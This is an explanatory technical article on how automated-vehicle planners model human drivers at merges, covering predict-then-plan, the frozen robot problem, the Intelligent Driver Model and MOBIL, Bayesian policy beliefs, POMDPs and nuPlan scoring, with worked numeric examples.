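# Modelling human drivers in the planning of automated vehicles

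## Planning when other drivers react to the car

An automated vehicle (AV) steers, accelerates and brakes by itself. Much of the time, human drivers hardly affect its decisions. For example, an AV following a steady truck along a motorway needs to know little about the truck driver. Human drivers matter when two road users need the same piece of road at the same moment, as in a merge, a left turn across traffic, or a street narrowed by parked cars. Traffic researchers call this an interaction, and *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it by that shared claim on space and by its influence on what both road users do. When an AV tries to enter a lane, a driver in that lane may brake to let it in or may close the gap, depending partly on how the AV moves. To merge, the AV therefore needs a driver model, which is any rule, function or network that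 predicts what a human driver will do, including in response to the AV.

### What the planner does in each cycle

The planner is the software that chooses the AV's next few seconds of motion. In *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023), a perception module turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, which the planner turns into a trajectory for the car to follow. The planner's inputs are a map, a route and the state, meaning the position, heading and speed of the AV and of everything near it. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) separates this physical state from a driver's internal state, which covers the driver's goals, habits and understanding of the scene. Sensors measure the physical state,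 but the planner has to infer the internal state from how the driver's car moves, or do without it.

The planner draws up candidate plans from the state. In *INTERACT*, for example, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) combine the centrelines of the AV's own and neighbouring lanes with five target speeds, then keep five candidates that differ clearly from one another. Each candidate covers 4 seconds, called the horizon, in steps of a tenth of a second. The planner forecasts where the other vehicles will be over that horizon and scores each candidate against the forecast. Collisions, leaving the road, slow progress, harsh braking and a short time to collision (TTC) all lower the score. TTC is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds. An optimiser then tries 240 small variations on each candidate, and the planner selects the best plan found.

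The AV carries out only the beginning of that plan. Within a fraction of a second it has new measurements and plans again from scratch. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes this scheme, known as receding horizon control. The next cycle corrects many forecast errors, such as placing a car half a metre too far forward. But if the forecast is wrong in the same way every time, each new plan repeats the mistake.

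In symbols, let h stand for everything the AV has observed so far, y for a possible future motion of the other vehicles, and c(plan, y) for the cost of driving a given plan while the others do y. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of plan = sum over y of p(y | h) × c(plan, y)

### Predict-then-plan and the frozen robot

The forecast p(y | h) in that formula does not depend on the car's plan. The software forecasts the other vehicles first and then plans around the forecasts as if they could not change, a method called predict-then-plan. This takes little compute, because one forecast serves every candidate plan. PDM-Closed, a planner from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), assumes that every vehicle will hold its current speed and direction for 8 seconds, which is about the simplest forecast possible.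 It then simulates a set of candidate plans against that forecast and drives the one with the highest score. It won a major planning competition, and researchers still use it as a baseline.

If the planner assumes that other drivers will never brake or move over, the AV can use only the gaps that already exist, and in dense traffic there may be none. The AV then stops at the end of the ramp and waits, finding no gap each time it forecasts. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described this behaviour in robots that move through crowds of pedestrians. Once a scene passes a certain complexity, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops. They named this the freezing robot problem, though "frozen robot" is now just as common.

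Trautman's thesis argues that better forecasts of people's movements are not enough to get a robot through a crowd. Many researchers pursued better forecasting because uncertainty about where each person will be grows with time until, a few seconds ahead, the forecast covers most of the floor. But suppose the planner knows every person's future path exactly. As more people enter a room of fixed size, their tracks cover more of the floor, and even the best robot path gets worse until no free path is left. Uncertainty about the tracks can only make this worse. The argument assumes that people don't react to the robot. Real people do, and they can cross packed rooms because everyone shifts a little for everyone else.

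Trautman tested planners with and without a model of mutual avoidance over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime. *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, reports that the planner without mutual avoidance was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, and the best planner with it in 19 per cent of 108. All the planners failed consistently above 0.8 people per square metre. These results may not carry over to motorways, because pedestrians can sidestep in a way that cars cannot. The case for road traffic rests more on argument. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that more accurate prediction does not help, because the planner still lacks the link from the AV's plan to the other drivers' motion.

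The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone will give way to whatever the robot does, which Trautman warns produces an overaggressive and possibly dangerous robot. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), an overview of the field, similarly reports that forecasts that depend on the AV's plan tend to make it more aggressive, while forecasts that ignore the plan tend to make it more passive. A forecast that depends on the plan can still predict that a driver will refuse to yield, and it makes the AV aggressive only when it predicts too much yielding.

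### A merge with fixed payoffs

A small example shows the two mistakes precisely. An AV is trying to merge in front of a human driver, and each can go or yield. The table lists the AV's payoff first and the human's second.

| | Human yields | Human goes |
|---|---|---|
| **AV goes** | 0, −2 | −100, −100 |
| **AV yields** | −4, −3 | −4, 0 |

The AV loses 4 points if it waits, whatever the human does. The human loses 2 points by braking to let the AV in. If both yield, both lose time, and if both go, they crash.

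Let q be the chance that the human keeps going when the AV enters. Entering is then worth (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−100) = −100q to the AV, and waiting is worth −4. The AV should enter only when −100q is greater than −4, that is, when q is below 4 per cent.

Suppose a predict-then-plan system makes this decision. Its forecaster has learned from recordings that drivers in the main lane keep going 90 per cent of the time, which is true, since in most of those recordings nobody was cutting in. The planner uses 0.9 for q, values entering at −90, and waits. It will do the same in the next cycle and the one after. Suppose also that when a car does enter, 99 drivers in 100 brake for it. The correct q is then 1 per cent, entering is worth −1, and the AV should have gone. The forecast was accurate about how often drivers keep going in general, but q is the probability that a driver keeps going when the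 AV enters.

The opposite mistake, underestimating q, is harder to notice. If the true q is 6 per cent but the planner uses zero, the AV enters every time and loses 6 points on average, while waiting would lose 4. But nothing goes wrong in 94 out of 100 merges, so the planner looks better than a cautious one.

Setting the penalty for a crash at only 25 times that of a short wait is also far too low. If C is the penalty for a collision, the threshold becomes 4/C. At C = 10,000 the AV should enter only if fewer than one driver in 2,500 would keep going, and at C = 1,000,000 only if fewer than one in 250,000 would. Even if every driver observed so far had given way, it would take about 75 encounters to be 95 per cent confident that q is below 4 per cent. The same confidence would take roughly 7,500 encounters for the threshold at C = 10,000 and 750,000 for the one at C = 1,000,000, and all of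 them would have to resemble the merge at hand. With a realistic penalty for crashes, the decision depends on the rare driver who is looking at a phone or is determined not to be overtaken, so a driver model that is right about 99.9 per cent of people can still lead to the wrong decision.

Real merges are workable because the AV can move gradually instead of choosing between two fixed actions. It can drift towards the line, watch how other drivers respond, and pull back. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) describes one such strategy, in which the car nudges into the lane and waits for its neighbour to brake and open a gap. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) builds the idea into the planner's cost function, which rewards motion that reveals what kind of driver the car faces. The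 reward shrinks as the driver's type becomes clear.

An invented example shows how much a nudge can help. Suppose one driver in ten will refuse to yield. Entering blind then carries an average penalty of 10, against 4 for waiting, so the AV should wait. A nudge adds a penalty of 0.5. Of the drivers who would yield, 90 per cent ease off when they see it; of those who would not, 2 per cent appear to. Only about 0.25 per cent of the drivers who ease off will then refuse to yield. If the AV enters when the driver eases off and otherwise withdraws, its average penalty is about 1.45. The benefit depends on the crash penalty C, however. At C = 10,000, the AV should enter only if the chance of refusal is below 0.04 per cent, so it needs more evidence than this nudge provides. Every merge also has a point after which the AV can no longer withdraw.

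### Where the forecast of the human comes from

The main families of driver model supply q for this merge in different ways. Rule-based models set the human's braking by formula. The best known, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), uses the car's speed, its gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. Other models assume that the driver maximises a reward. With the payoffs above, such a driver always brakes for an AV that is already in the lane, because −2 is better than −100, so q is zero. Game-theoretic models also assume that the human reasons about the AV. Learned predictors estimate the response from recorded traffic. Learned driving policies are networks that can drive a car, and a planner can use one to control the human's car in a rollout, a simulated run of the next few seconds.

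All of them face the same circular problem. The AV's best move depends on q, and q depends on the AV's move, because the human does best to go if the AV waits and to brake if it enters. The human is also guessing at what the AV will do. Forecasting first and planning second ignores the AV's effect on the human. Planning first and forecasting the reaction afterwards ignores the human's effect on the AV's plan, and Distelzweig and colleagues object that this only reverses the direction of the dependence. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) instead generate separate forecasts for each future motion that the AV is considering, so p(y | h) becomes p(y | h, plan) in the formula for expected cost. This gives the right q for the merge if the forecasting model is good, but it requires many more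 forecasts per cycle.

### Closed-loop simulation, log replay and the nuPlan score

Researchers cannot test thousands of risky merges on real people, so they mostly compare planners in simulation. The standard benchmark is nuPlan, which was built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore and is described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos et al., 2024). Its open-loop test compares the planner's output with what the human driver did, without carrying out the plan. In its closed-loop test, the simulated AV drives its plan, and its actions change what happens next. A planner's scores on the two tests can differ widely. A network trained to imitate human drivers scored 0.90 out of 1 in open loop and 0.67 in closed loop with reactive traffic, while a simple planner that follows the IDM scored 0.30 in open loop and 0.76 in closed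 loop.

Closed-loop simulation still needs a way to move the other vehicles. Under log replay, they repeat their recorded motion exactly, whatever the AV does. This makes the assumption behind predict-then-plan true by construction. A human who drove on in the recording will drive on in the simulation, even into the AV, so q is 1. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) gave planners the true futures of other vehicles, which under log replay are just the recording. Reactive traffic has no such fixed record, so the study had to generate the futures with the IDM. In nuPlan's reactive mode, the IDM drives the other vehicles along their lanes, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log. This choice can itself change a planner's score.

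The score for a scenario, which later papers quote on a scale from 0 to 100, is a weighted average multiplied by a set of penalties. The average covers TTC (weight 5), progress along the route (5), respect for the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The penalties can reduce the score to zero for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic or failing to make progress, so an AV that never leaves the ramp scores 0. If an AV that waits for a later gap loses half the progress marks and nothing else, it scores (5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2)/16, or about 84. Entering scores 100 if the human yields and 0 after an at-fault crash, so a planner that maximises its expected score should enter whenever q is below about 16 per cent. This threshold is four times the one implied by the merge payoffs, which were already too lenient.

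Most nuPlan scenes require little interaction with other drivers. PDM-Closed, which cannot change lanes, scores 92 on the common validation set. Hallgarten and colleagues built interPlan to expose this weakness. They altered nuPlan scenes to create 80 scenarios with obstacles, accident sites, jaywalkers and compulsory lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. Some of the simulated drivers brake as soon as the AV enters their lane, while more assertive ones react only once it has fully merged. The score also depends on how many of the required lane changes the AV completes. PDM-Closed scored only 42 on interPlan. It still scored 62 on the lane-change scenes without ever reaching the goal lane, so a planner can get most of the points there by staying in its lane.

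By September 2026, planners had come to score almost the same in ordinary scenes. On the validation set with reactive traffic, Distelzweig and colleagues list PDM-Closed at 92.1, their own INTERACT at 93.2, and TerraZero, a policy trained by driving among copies of itself, at 94.2. On the 80 interPlan scenarios, the same three planners score 41.9, 58.3 and 70.9.

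## Rule-based driver models and hidden intentions

By the 1950s, traffic engineers were writing formulas for how one car follows another. Developers of automated-vehicle planners later adopted such formulas because a computer can evaluate one thousands of times per planning cycle and an engineer can trace any result to the term that produced it. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula, dates from 2000.

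### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM sets a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv, which is the driver's speed minus that of the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

*Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) lists six parameters: the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking b, the desired speed v₀, the exponent δ, the minimum gap s₀ and the time gap T, which is how many seconds the driver likes to stay behind the car ahead.

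The terms 1 − (v/v₀)^δ describe driving on an empty road. With δ at its usual value of 4, a driver at half the desired speed still uses 94 per cent of the maximum acceleration, and this falls to zero at the desired speed. The last term slows the driver behind another car and depends on the ratio of the desired gap s* to the actual gap s. The desired gap is the sum of the distance the driver keeps at a standstill, the distance covered in T seconds, and an allowance for closing in on a slower car. The last term is 1 when the two gaps are equal, at which point the driver stops accelerating, and 4 when the actual gap is half the desired one.

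The factor √(ab) in the allowance keeps braking gentle. When a driver approaches a stationary obstacle, the constant braking that would stop the car just in time is k = v²/2s. If the closing allowance dominates, the last term reduces to k²/b. When k is below the comfortable value b, the driver therefore brakes more softly than k, and k rises. When k is above b, the driver brakes harder than k, and k falls. In both cases the braking moves towards b. *Dynamics-matched Physical Reservoir Computing for Undersensed Traffic Prediction* (2026) notes that braking exceeds b only in dangerous situations, such as when a car cuts in with too small a gap.

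The IDM can also control the AV, as it does in the simple planner that beat a learned one in nuPlan's closed-loop test. PDM-Closed, from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, generates its candidate plans by running the IDM at five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, along three paths a metre apart.

### A cut-in that the formula misjudges

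The IDM can predict unrealistically hard braking when an AV merges close in front of another car. Suppose the driver behind is travelling at 25 m/s and wants to travel at 30 m/s, with a time gap of 1.5 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 1.5 m/s². The AV enters 20 m ahead, moving 3 m/s slower. The driver's desired gap is then 2 + 37.5 + 30.6, or about 70 m, which is 3.5 times the actual gap. Squaring that ratio gives a braking term of 12.3 m/s², which the free-road term reduces by 0.5 m/s². The IDM therefore predicts braking of about 11.8 m/s², which is harder than most cars can brake even in an emergency.

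The driver hardly needs to brake. If the AV holds its speed, constant braking of 3²/(2 × 20), or about 0.2 m/s², avoids contact, and the TTC is nearly 7 seconds. A person would ease off the accelerator and let the gap grow again. *Enhanced Intelligent Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) attributes the difference to the model's braking term. This term guards against the worst case, in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can to a standstill. Human drivers trust that this won't happen without a reason, which is why many of them drive less than a second behind the next car without an accident.

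Changing the parameters does not solve the problem. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses three sets of parameter values, for timid, normal and aggressive drivers. The last row of the table shows the same cut-in with these values.

| | Timid | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed (m/s) | 27.8 | 33.3 | 38.9 |
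| Time gap (s) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Minimum gap (m) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Comfortable braking (m/s²) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| **Predicted braking at the cut-in (m/s²)** | 18.1 | 12.5 | 6.5 |

Even the aggressive driver makes something close to an emergency stop.

Kesting and colleagues repaired the formula with a second estimate of the braking needed, which assumes that the car ahead will keep its present acceleration for the next few seconds. For a car ahead at steady speed this estimate is −Δv²/2s, here −0.2 m/s². Where the IDM brakes harder than that, the repaired model uses

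(1 − c) × IDM + c × [estimate + b × tanh((IDM − estimate)/b)]

with c, the "coolness factor", at 0.99. The tanh function never falls below −1, so the bracket can never lie more than b below the estimate, however extreme the IDM's answer. At the cut-in the repaired model brakes at about 1.8 m/s². Kesting and colleagues also simulated a car merging 10 m ahead at the same speed of 80 km/h. The IDM car hit the assumed physical limit of 8 m/s², and the repaired one stayed within 2 m/s² yet lost slightly less speed overall. When the closing speed was 30 km/h, both models braked near the limit at first, as they should, and the repaired car came within 4 m of the other instead of 5.5 m. *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (2025) still uses this repair, with the same value of c.

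### The MOBIL lane-change rule

The IDM says nothing about when a driver changes lane. The usual companion rule is MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes". It first checks safety: the driver who would end up behind must not have to brake harder than a limit b_safe. It then checks whether the change is worthwhile:

own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

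Each gain is a car's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration before. The politeness factor p weights the other drivers' gains. In *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020), drivers with a positive p are altruistic, those with a p of zero are egoistic, and those with a negative p are aggressive. Suppose a lane change gives the driver a gain of 0.6 m/s², the new follower −0.8 and the old follower 0.1. With p = 0.5 the total is 0.25, above the normal driver's threshold of 0.1, so the driver changes lanes. For a timid driver with p = 1 the total is −0.1, so the driver stays.

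MOBIL needs a car-following model to calculate these accelerations, so it inherits that model's errors. In the cut-in above, the IDM predicts that the car behind the AV will brake at 11.8 m/s², so MOBIL rejects the manoeuvre. With a limit of 2 m/s², it would require a gap of about 44 m. The repaired model predicts 1.8 m/s², so the manoeuvre passes the same check at 20 m. A planner that uses MOBIL with the IDM to check its own lane changes can therefore reject gaps that human drivers use every day, because one term in the IDM overestimates how hard the following driver will brake.

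*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) kept the standard parameter values of the lane-change rule MOBIL instead of estimating them from highD, a set of motorway recordings, because lane changes are too rare in those recordings to fit the rule reliably.

### Nudging and negotiation

The only other vehicle the IDM takes into account is the car ahead in the same lane. An AV that signals or drifts towards the line has no effect on the formula until a further rule counts it as the car ahead, and then the gap jumps. In the merge with fixed payoffs, an IDM driver keeps going whatever the AV does beside the lane, and always brakes once the AV is in it. So q, the chance that the human keeps going when the AV enters, is zero. The model can therefore lead a planner into either mistake, since one that counts only collisions will enter every time and one that also penalises hard braking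 by others will hardly ever enter.

One way to make a rule-based driver respond to a car alongside is to give it a cooperation level c between 0 and 1, as *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) does. The driver estimates how long it and the merging car will each take to reach the merge point, and treats the merging car as the car ahead if that car's time is less than c times its own. If the AV is 3 seconds from the merge point and the driver is 4 seconds away, a driver with c = 1 gives way. A driver with c = 0.5 would give way only if the AV were less than 2 seconds away, and one with c = 0 ignores the AV until it passes the merge point.

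Isele (2019), in *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, adds two thresholds to the IDM, both based on how far the AV has moved sideways. The driver starts to react at the first threshold, moves forward to block the AV, and gives way at the second. Because Isele draws the thresholds at random, a simulated driver can begin by blocking and then back off, as if changing their mind. Neither these thresholds nor the rule from Bouton and colleagues comes from measurements of real drivers. Isele chose behaviour that seemed reasonable and varied, and Bouton and colleagues concede that their rule may not match human driving precisely.

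### Estimating which policy a driver follows

The cooperation level is something the AV's sensors cannot measure. Planners handle it by assuming that each driver follows one of a few policies, where a policy is a rule that turns the current situation into an action ("keep the lane", "give way"). The planner then keeps a belief, its current probabilities over those policies, and revises it with Bayes' rule whenever it sees the driver move:

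new belief in "yields" = P(motion | yields) × old belief / [P(motion | yields) × old belief + P(motion | goes) × (1 − old belief)]

Bouton and colleagues compute the two likelihoods by simulating the previous scene half a second forward under each hypothesis and comparing the results with what the car did. They allow for errors with a standard deviation of 1 m in position and 1 m/s in speed. Without that allowance, a single observation would be enough to decide between the hypotheses, because neither simulated driver behaves randomly.

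Suppose the planner starts with a 10 per cent belief that the human driver in the merge will keep going. The "yields" policy predicts that the car will lose 1 m/s in the next half-second, the "goes" policy predicts no change, and the car loses 1 m/s. Considering speed alone, that observation is 1.65 times as likely under "yields", so the belief in "goes" falls to about 6 per cent. Five such observations in a row, or two and a half seconds of steady slowing, reduce it to 0.9 per cent.

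Other planners use richer beliefs. *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (Kruse, Yel and colleagues, 2022) tracks cooperation with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses at once and gives more weight to the ones that match what the driver does. *Multipolicy Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving via Changepoint-based Behavior Prediction* (Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) looks back over the last 30 seconds of a car's motion to find when its policy seems to have changed, then compares policies only on the stretch since the latest change. On 67 recorded trajectories, this identified the right manoeuvre more than 85 per cent of the time once half of it was over. A merging AV would often need the answer earlier, and the method did poorly before 30 per cent of the manoeuvre was over.

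Planners perform badly when they assume a fixed level of driver cooperation instead of maintaining a belief about it. Bouton and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated merges into traffic moving at about 5 m/s with some gaps under 2 m. A planner that assumed every driver would cooperate merged fastest but often collided. The planner that assumed nobody would cooperate was the slowest and timed out most often, and its collision rate was still well above 1 per cent. Only the planner that was given every driver's true cooperation level had no collisions, though it also timed out in a significant number of runs.

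### The value of edging forward

A belief also lets the planner work out what a nudge is worth. Give the AV in the merge a third action, edging towards the line, which costs 1 point and, unlike the nudge in the earlier example, reveals the human's intention with certainty. If the human yields, the AV enters at no further cost. If the human keeps going, the AV waits and loses the usual 4 points. Edging is therefore worth

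−1 + (1 − q) × 0 + q × (−4) = −1 − 4q

| Chance the human goes (q) | Enter at once | Yield | Edge forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.5 | −4 | −1.02 |
| 10% | −10 | −4 | −1.4 |
| 50% | −50 | −4 | −3 |
| 80% | −80 | −4 | −4.2 |

Entering at once is best only when q is below about 1 per cent, and yielding without trying is best only when q is above 75 per cent. Between those values, it is best to find out the other driver's intention first.

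The general framework for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Sunberg and Kochenderfer define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the state and action, a reward, a set of possible observations, the probability of each observation, and a discount on later rewards. In driving, the state includes what other drivers intend, but the observations cover only how their cars move. A solution is a policy that maps every belief to an action and maximises the expected sum of future rewards. The −4q in the value of edging is such a future reward, because it comes from the best action at the AV's belief after edging.

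Solving a POMDP exactly is impractical for a problem the size of a road scene. The number of possible futures multiplies with every action and observation, and even finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is expected. Planners therefore approximate the solution by sampling a tree of possible futures and spending most of the computation on promising branches.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer measured how much a planner gains by accounting for the hidden state. Their simulated AV had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane motorway within 1,000 m, among drivers who followed the IDM and MOBIL with parameters ranging from timid to aggressive. A planner that assumed every driver was normal often reached the far lane but caused many unsafe situations. Another treated each driver's character as a new random draw at every step, so it could not learn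 about individual drivers. It was safe but never succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Compared with these two, the POMDP planner typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. The simulated drivers could not crash, so "unsafe" meant that a vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or fell below 15 m/s. The 20 m cut-in above counts as unsafe with all three types of driver, though a real driver would barely notice it. The measured gain therefore depends partly on how the IDM brakes.

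The gain also depended on how strongly drivers' traits were correlated. When a single level of aggressiveness determined all of a driver's parameters, the planner could infer them from a few observed behaviours. A much simpler planner, which treated its best estimate of each driver as certain, then did almost as well as one with complete information. When the parameters varied independently, the full POMDP planner performed clearly better than the simpler one.

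A popular shortcut called QMDP assumes that the planner will know everything after its next action, whatever that action is. It takes much less computation, but Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that it gives the planner no reason to sacrifice reward for information. In the merge, if the AV can also stay where it is for one cycle, losing 0.5 points and learning nothing, QMDP values this option at −0.5 − 4q because it assumes that the human's intention will be known by the next cycle. At q = 10 per cent that is −0.9, which beats −1.4 for edging, so the AV stays put. Since it has learned nothing, the values are the same in the next cycle and it stays put again. After eight cycles it has lost 4 points, as many as it would have lost by yielding, and it is still waiting at the line. In the motorway task, the AV did not need to sacrifice reward to learn about other drivers, and QMDP often performed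 nearly as well as the full planner.

### Multipolicy decision making

In *MPDM* (multipolicy decision making), Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues restricted both the AV and the other drivers to a short list of hand-written policies, such as keeping the lane or changing lane to the left. The planner removes any policy that does not currently apply. It simulates the rest 10 seconds ahead in quarter-second steps, with every car reacting to the others, and scores each rollout on distance to the goal, comfort and lane choice. The AV then follows the policy with the best score. The planner chooses a policy about once a second, which is too slow for an emergency, so each policy must include its own collision avoidance, and the chosen policy updates the car's controls 30 to 50 times a second.

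In a simulated merge, the AV pulled into a gap that was not yet large enough, because in its rollout the car behind slowed down. With the predicted reactions switched off, it waited until two cars had passed. The simulated drivers used the same policy, with the same parameters, as the planner's own rollouts, so the planner's driver model was correct. On a closed test track, the team's real car completed 14 overtaking manoeuvres.

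This first version assigned each driver only the most likely policy. In the merge, that treats q = 10 per cent as zero, so the AV enters, at an average loss of 10. Scenario trees avoid this by listing every decision a driver could make at every step, as *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) does, but they grow quickly. Three possible decisions at each of ten steps give 59,049 sequences for one driver, and the study limits its analysis to a single human-driven car.

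Galceran and colleagues kept the short list of policies and added the belief about which one each surrounding car is following. Their planner draws combinations of policies for these cars, simulates each combination against each policy of the AV, and weights the results by probability. One rollout took a median of 270 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and four ran in parallel. Four vehicles with three policies each give 81 combinations before the planner discards those that do not apply. The planner could try every combination for up to about four vehicles, but has to sample when there are more. In one simulated scenario, using only the most likely combination changed 3 per cent of decisions. Adding combinations of nearly equal probability removed those errors, but this would not help at the merge, where the combination that matters has a probability of 10 per cent.

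Each car in an MPDM rollout keeps its policy to the end, apart from a few built-in switches such as returning to lane keeping after a lane change, so the planner undervalues edging forward. An AV that edges for the whole rollout loses 1 for edging and 4 for never getting in, so the policy scores −5 and the planner never picks it. *Efficient Uncertainty-aware Decision-making for Automated Driving Using Guided Branching* (2020) lets the AV change policy within the rollout, which makes MPDM one branch of a larger tree. It also makes steadier decisions from one planning cycle to the next. But a fixed sequence of edging and then entering scores −1 − 100q, or −11 at q = 10 per cent. Only a plan whose later steps depend on what the driver does in between achieves the value of −1.4. *MARC* (2023), a later method in this line, moves towards such contingency plans. It simulates each AV policy, and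 if the result fails a safety check, it simulates again with a fallback policy.

The search has since become much faster. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vec-QMDP*, rearranged it so that an ordinary processor handles many sampled futures at once. Their planner builds its search tree 227 to 1,073 times faster than an earlier planner that handles the futures one by one, and it can respond to a dangerous interaction within 14 milliseconds. Earlier POMDP planners commonly made a decision only every half-second to two seconds, according to *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023). The AV chooses among nine actions, which include shifting a metre to either side within a lane. The planner outscored learned planners on nuPlan without any training data. However, much of the speed comes from the QMDP shortcut. The other cars in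 each sampled future also follow fixed paths, so the planner accounts for uncertainty about what drivers will do, but not about how they will respond to the AV. For example, moving a metre towards a driver cannot make that driver slow down in the simulation.

MPDM is also used outside the laboratory, in the driving software of the AV developer May Mobility, according to the company's white paper *Autonomy at Scale* (2023).

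### Drivers who match none of the policies

Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the listed policies. If the true driver follows none of them, the probability goes to whichever policy fits the observations best, and further observations can make the planner almost certain of it. Suppose the driver in the merge does not intend to yield but is slowing by 0.8 m/s every half-second to read a road sign. The "yields" policy predicts a loss of 1 m/s in each half-second and the "goes" policy predicts no loss, so each observation favours "yields" by a factor of 1.35. After four seconds, the planner's belief in "goes" has fallen from 10 to 1 per cent, and the planner rates entering at once as the best action, but the driver accelerates after reading the sign.

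A driver who changes their mind causes a similar problem. Brown and colleagues observe that these recursive estimators retain old evidence well but can be slow to discard it. In the earlier example, five observations of slowing brought the belief in "goes" down to 0.9 per cent. If the driver then stops slowing, it takes ten more observations, or five seconds, before the planner assigns "goes" the higher probability. Searching for changepoints, as Galceran and colleagues do, helps by discarding the evidence from before the change. The alternative is to estimate the intention afresh from the last few moments, but that estimate fluctuates with measurement noise.

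In the merge, let m be the chance that a driver who appears to yield keeps going after all. Edging forward is then worth −1 − 4q − 100m(1 − q). At q = 10 per cent, this is better than yielding only if m is below about 3 per cent, and a higher collision penalty lowers that limit in proportion. A small share of drivers whose behaviour is not on the planner's list can therefore cancel the benefit of edging forward.

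One safeguard is to test whether any policy fits a car's behaviour. Galceran and colleagues score each car on how well the policies explain its recent history and on whether one policy dominates that history. They flag a car as anomalous if its score is less than half the lowest score in a set of ordinary recordings. The test correctly flagged two bicycles crossing from the pavement and a bus making a very wide turn, and it did not flag three ordinary cars. The planner then simulated a flagged vehicle with a simple generic policy, but the team had not yet implemented any cautious response, such as slowing down. Such a test would probably not flag the driver reading the sign, because slowing by 0.8 m/s looks much like slowing by 1 m/s.

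Another safeguard is to plan for a wider range of drivers. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that performance dropped considerably when drivers varied more than the planners assumed, but hardly at all when they varied less. They recommend overestimating the variety, which helps with a driver who keeps an unusually short time gap but not with one who does not follow the IDM at all.

Isele's planner estimates each driver's willingness to yield with a running average of whether the driver has been yielding so far. It rules out any move that would end in a collision if the driver made the worse of the predicted responses. Before the AV commits, it must still be able to slow down and return to its lane. This protects against wrong probabilities, because the AV must have a way out even for responses that the planner rates as unlikely. It does not cover responses that the planner fails to predict,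 and Isele warns that these may still be dangerous.

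## Drivers as reward maximisers and leader-follower planning

A rule-based driver model responds only to what its designers included in the rule, so the IDM does not respond to a car drifting towards the lane line. An alternative is to specify a driver's goals and compute the response that best meets them. A driver who wants to keep moving, stay in lane and avoid a crash has a best response to a nudge, a blocked lane or a car reversing at a crossing, even if no engineer wrote a rule for these cases. The planner can then choose the AV's plan by considering how the driver would respond to each candidate.

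### Reward functions and the noisy-rational driver

A reward function is a formula that scores driving outcomes. Most researchers in this field write it as a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × f₁ + w₂ × f₂ + w₃ × f₃ + …

Each f is a feature, a quantity a computer can measure from a trajectory, and each w is a weight for how much the driver cares about it. Two features, seconds lost with a weight of −1 and collision with a weight of −100, reproduce the human's payoffs in the merge with fixed payoffs. A driver who loses 2 seconds by braking for the AV scores −2, one who loses 3 seconds because both cars hesitate scores −3, and one who hits the AV scores −100.

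Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, describe a human driver with five such features: distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, heading, and closeness to the other car. The closeness feature is highest at the other car and falls off smoothly around it, more slowly along the direction of travel than across it.

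For a driver who always takes the highest-scoring option, q (the chance that the human keeps going when the AV enters) is zero. Real drivers are less dependable. The usual correction is the noisy-rational driver, who picks better options more often, but not always:

P(option) = exp(β × R(option)) / sum of exp(β × R) over all options

The parameter beta (β) sets how reliably the driver chooses the best option. At β = 0 the driver chooses at random, and as β grows the driver comes close to always choosing it. Once the AV is in the lane, the driver's options are worth −2 and −100, so the formula reduces to q = 1/(1 + exp(98β)).

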